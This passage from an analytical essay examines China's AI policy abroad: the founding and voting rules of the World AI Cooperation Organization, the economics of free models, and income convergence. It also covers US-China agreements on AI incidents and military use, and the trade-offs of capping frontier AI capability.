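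Slower adoption could still reduce developers' spending on new models by lowering their revenue. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and spends 50 on training new models. Labour-intensive customers supply 40 of the revenue, and official caution leads them to cut their spending by a quarter. Revenue falls to 90 and, at the same ratio, the training budget falls to 45. Suppose also that the price of computing drops by 30% a year. After three and a half months, 45 would then buy as much computing as 50 buys today, so the next model would arrive a little later but be no safer. The link is weaker still in China, because factories can use free models and state funds could make up a shortfall.

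Caution about replacing workers would reduce some harms from AI. A hospital or power company that keeps experienced staff can catch an AI system's mistakes and keep running when the system fails. But the October guidelines favour AI in dangerous jobs. A power grid employs few people for its size, and some of the work is dangerous, so a policy designed to protect jobs could easily speed up the use of AI in grid control rooms while slowing it in clothing factories.

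## The World AI Cooperation Organization and China's offer to other countries

Chinese developers have no legal duty to test whether their best models could escape human control, but the government could still agree on limits with other countries. Xi Jinping often calls for AI to stay under human control, but China has mostly offered other countries access to AI through free models, shared infrastructure and training. Officials are applying the reasoning behind AI Plus abroad, which is that a country's economy grows when it uses AI widely.

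### Thirty-eight founders and one ratification

The Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of the plan's 13 points concern the supply of resources such as computing power, clean electricity, data, open-source software, and training for countries short of skills. One point, on safety, proposes risk tests, stricter handling of riskier systems, and sharing information about threats. The plan does not limit how capable a model may become, and no country has to follow it.

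Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the founders. Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported.

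The United States and the European Union did not join WAICO. Rivalry with China, the host, is a more likely reason for the American absence than Washington's hostility to AI regulation, because WAICO does not regulate anyone. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, attributes the absence to that hostility.

Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, analysed the agreement article by article. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, support open-source software, and work with the UN and other organisations. It covers only civilian AI. None of these functions lets it inspect a developer, test a model or penalise a member.

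A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 founders ratify, the quorum will be 26 countries, and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13 votes as enough for the original 29, but it would take 14, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) China has one vote and no veto. Its influence will come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology, and perhaps from funding, since the Council may accept contributions from companies and individuals as well as governments.

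The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, and the ministry presented China as the first country to do so. No second ratification seemed to have been announced by early December, so WAICO probably did not yet exist in law, although Xi had declared its creation in July. Magliveras worries that an organisation of three members could take a decision on one vote. That could happen only if one member were absent and another abstained, but a three-member body would still have little claim to represent the world.

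### Why a free model can be a development good

In his July speech, printed in People's Daily (2026), Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth and urged countries to share it through open-source development. The economic case for sharing the models themselves is strong, since an extra copy costs almost nothing and charging for it only keeps out users who would benefit.

Running a free model still costs money for computing and engineers. Suppose a tax office pays 100,000 dollars a year for a closed model, of which 30,000 covers computing. An open model of the same quality removes the other 70,000, but the office now needs two engineers at 40,000 each, so its total cost rises to 110,000 dollars. If ten offices share the two engineers, they pay 380,000 in total, compared with a million for the closed model. Free models therefore help poor countries most when somebody also supplies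 engineers and computing, or when a hosting company spreads their cost over many customers.

China has promised training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system for weather warnings, according to the researcher Veronika Blablová in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak think tank. She thinks WAICO mostly seems to group together projects China already runs with individual countries. There is no public budget or list of projects to check this against.

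China also has a commercial motive. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at Natixis, writes in the same collection that Chinese leaders want open models to become the world's default, which would undercut the prices American companies can charge. She adds that Chinese companies earn almost nothing from the models themselves. Other countries can count on free models only as long as Chinese investors, the companies' other businesses or the state pay to develop new ones.

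Chinese officials blame American export controls for obstructing this sharing. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, opposes barriers that disrupt AI supply chains. In April 2026 the foreign ministry accused Washington of "technological coercion" (CGTN, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*, 2026). Because of the controls, Chinese developers have fewer good chips for training the models they give away, and Chinese builders of data centres abroad have fewer to install. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

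The complaint is weaker when officials make it on behalf of poorer countries, which can mostly buy American chips if they can afford them. An American rule of January 2025 would have capped sales to many of them, but Washington withdrew it in May, before it took effect. China has also restricted its own exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips Washington still lets them buy, because China is building up its own supply. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, China's chip shortage is partly its own choice.

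### A new convergence or a new divergence

In the introduction to his book, Cai Fang contrasts the "Great Divergence" after the Industrial Revolution, when rich countries pulled away from the rest, with the "Great Convergence" that began in the 1990s, when globalisation helped poorer countries catch up. He thinks AI could lead to either, depending on human choices and to a large degree on China's. He also argues that if China is at the technological frontier, it can help other developing countries keep catching up.

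Whether incomes converge depends on the difference between countries' growth rates. Suppose a rich country has ten times the income per person of a poor one and grows by 1.5% a year, while the poor one grows by 4.5%. The ratio falls from ten to five in about 24 years. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth in the rich country but only 0.3 in the poor one, because fewer firms there use it, halving the ratio takes about 31 years. If AI adds one point in both, it still takes about 24 years. Incomes diverge only if AI adds much more to growth in the rich country, such as four points against half a point.

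Free models could narrow the difference in adoption, but AI can also affect poor countries by changing where factories are built. Much of the convergence between poor and rich countries' incomes since the 1990s came from factories moving to places with low wages. Suppose wages are 30% of a shirt's cost in China and a third as high in Tanzania, so moving production there saves 20% of the cost. If Chinese robots reduce wages to 10% of the cost, and the same robots are available in Tanzania, moving saves less than 7%, which shipping and unreliable electricity could easily offset. Dongguan subsidized automation partly to keep factories that might otherwise have left for cheaper countries. Automating factories this way makes it harder for other countries to industrialize as China did.

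Critics call this "pulling up the ladder". China's foreign ministry rejected the charge in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), saying that China provides affordable industrial equipment, technology and expertise. Cheap equipment helps factories that already have customers, but it does not restore the advantage of low wages.

The International Monetary Fund's ranking of how well prepared countries are for AI, which Cai cites, places China 31st overall and 14th in digital infrastructure, but 37th in skills and labour policy and 41st in regulation and ethics. Infrastructure is therefore the most promising part of China's offer, and China has less to teach about helping displaced workers.

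### Sharing, standards and limits

China's record differs sharply between three kinds of coordination.

| Kind of coordination | Agreed | Proposed | Declined or not joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technology and skills | UN resolution on building AI skills (2024), Paris statement (2025), WAICO agreement (2026) | Action Plan, free models, training | No major agreement |
| Common standards and incident reporting | Channel with the United States for AI incidents (2026) | Standards work in WAICO, sharing information on threats | Paris Call (2026) |
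| Limits on the most capable systems | Human involvement in major military decisions (2026, on the American account) | Human control of AI, with no threshold | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul (2024) |

China has led on sharing AI, and drafted the 2024 resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. In February 2025 it joined about 60 countries and organisations in signing the Paris AI summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The signatories promised to share knowledge about AI's effects on the labour market, prepare better for changes in workplaces and training, and use AI to improve productivity, skills and working conditions. They also endorsed "social dialogue", meaning talks between governments, employers and unions.

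These provisions require little new from China, since they closely match what its ministries were already planning. The special survey in the October 2026 guidelines would give China findings to share if the government publishes them. Social dialogue fits less well, because China permits only one union federation, under the Party's leadership. The statement is not binding, and no signatory promised to slow AI adoption or compensate workers.

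China wants governments to have a large role in setting standards. It supports the two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might fill this gap with binding principles, but WAICO has no power over the countries where most frontier developers are based, apart from China.

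WAICO could still influence standards in practice. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, expects it to train officials and build networks that gradually make China's approach, including state control of information, look normal. Blablová thinks standards will spread mainly along with Chinese models, some of which are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. If so, stricter testing in China would do more to protect users abroad than anything the Council adopts.

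China has made more progress on incident reporting with the United States than in any multilateral body. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank by mistake, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the announcement does not require either side to report incidents that stay within its own borders, and those would teach other developers the most.

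The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 goes a little further. Six countries and ten companies agreed to shared alerts about serious incidents and to outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed. China's own Action Plan proposes similar alerts, so they are unlikely to have been the obstacle. Outside testing is a likelier one, but only six governments signed, so China's absence may not mean much.

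China has agreed to the least on limits to AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump opposed global rules and Xi called for safety cooperation and human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months before that understanding, China had declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. These cases are few, but they suggest that Beijing prefers to settle military questions directly with Washington.

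The Shenzhen agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not limit the capability of the systems developers build. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the article does not describe the guardrails. It also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. Any limit on superintelligence would need a definition. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained open. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

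### Would China gain from limits at the frontier?

There is a good economic argument that China should want limits on the most capable AI systems. It expects most of its growth to come from using AI in factories, offices and hospitals, where existing models still have a lot to offer. It has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it is less likely to win a race to build the largest models. And if a developer anywhere lost control of a dangerous system, China would suffer too.

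The fear that limits would freeze America's lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading American developer trains its best model with 100 units of computing and the leading Chinese one with 20, and both double every year. After three years the result would be:

| Rule | American developer | Chinese developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 800 | 160 | 5 |
| Both stay at their present level | 100 | 20 | 5 |
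| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Chinese negotiators would have good reason to refuse a standstill, which would freeze the gap between the two countries, and to consider a common ceiling, which would close it. American negotiators would probably dislike the ceiling for the same reason. Bessent said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

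Even a ceiling would leave the United States with an advantage, because a country with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies of the same model. Those copies could do research, write software or attack computer networks. Developers could also keep improving their training methods without using more computing, so the ceiling would have to limit what models can do, which is much harder to measure than computing.

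China also benefits when the leading AI models keep improving. Followers can learn which methods work from published research and the leaders' products, without paying for the failures. American officials accuse Chinese companies of also taking intellectual property from American laboratories, a charge the Chinese foreign ministry calls "utterly groundless". Whether or not the charge is true, a country can adopt new models cheaply by waiting some months for low-cost versions, and a ceiling on AI capabilities would end that supply.

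The value of that supply depends on how many firms use AI. In the earlier illustration, AI helped with 20% of the economy's tasks and saved 5% of all costs at full adoption. Suppose better models helped with 30% of tasks and saved 7.5%. If 30% of firms use AI, the better models save an extra 0.75% of costs, and China could gain as much by raising adoption of today's models to 45%. If 90% of firms use AI, as China plans by 2030, the better models save an extra 2.25%. On these assumptions, a ceiling would cost China three times as much at 90% adoption as at 30%, so its economic interest in a limit is probably strongest now and will weaken as adoption rises.

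Concern about jobs, however, is a reason to limit AI capability. Cai's second phase, in which training no longer protects anyone, depends on models matching human intelligence. A ceiling below that level would give schools, pension funds and older workers more time to adjust. It would protect jobs better than caution about automation in garment factories does, because it would also apply to American competitors, so Chinese companies would not lose orders to them by holding back. Chinese officials do not seem to have made this argument abroad, where they talk about jobs mainly as a subject for research and training.

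Their public statements therefore give only weak evidence of how they weigh these interests. China gives up nothing by calling for human control while Trump rejects global rules, since nobody will ask Beijing to sign anything. A proposal with a specific threshold, or a duty on Chinese developers to test for dangerous capabilities, would be much better evidence. Leaders who regard AI as a strategic high ground may also want to catch up regardless of the economics.

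Verification could be the hardest problem even if both sides wanted a ceiling. Inspectors would have to know roughly how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are used for. Washington would want the same information to enforce its export controls, so a Chinese company that disclosed its chips could lose its suppliers or its access to rented computing abroad. Beijing is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while that risk remains, but Washington would probably not relax its controls until inspections had taken place. The United States could promise not to use inspection results to enforce its controls, but Chinese officials would have to trust that promise.
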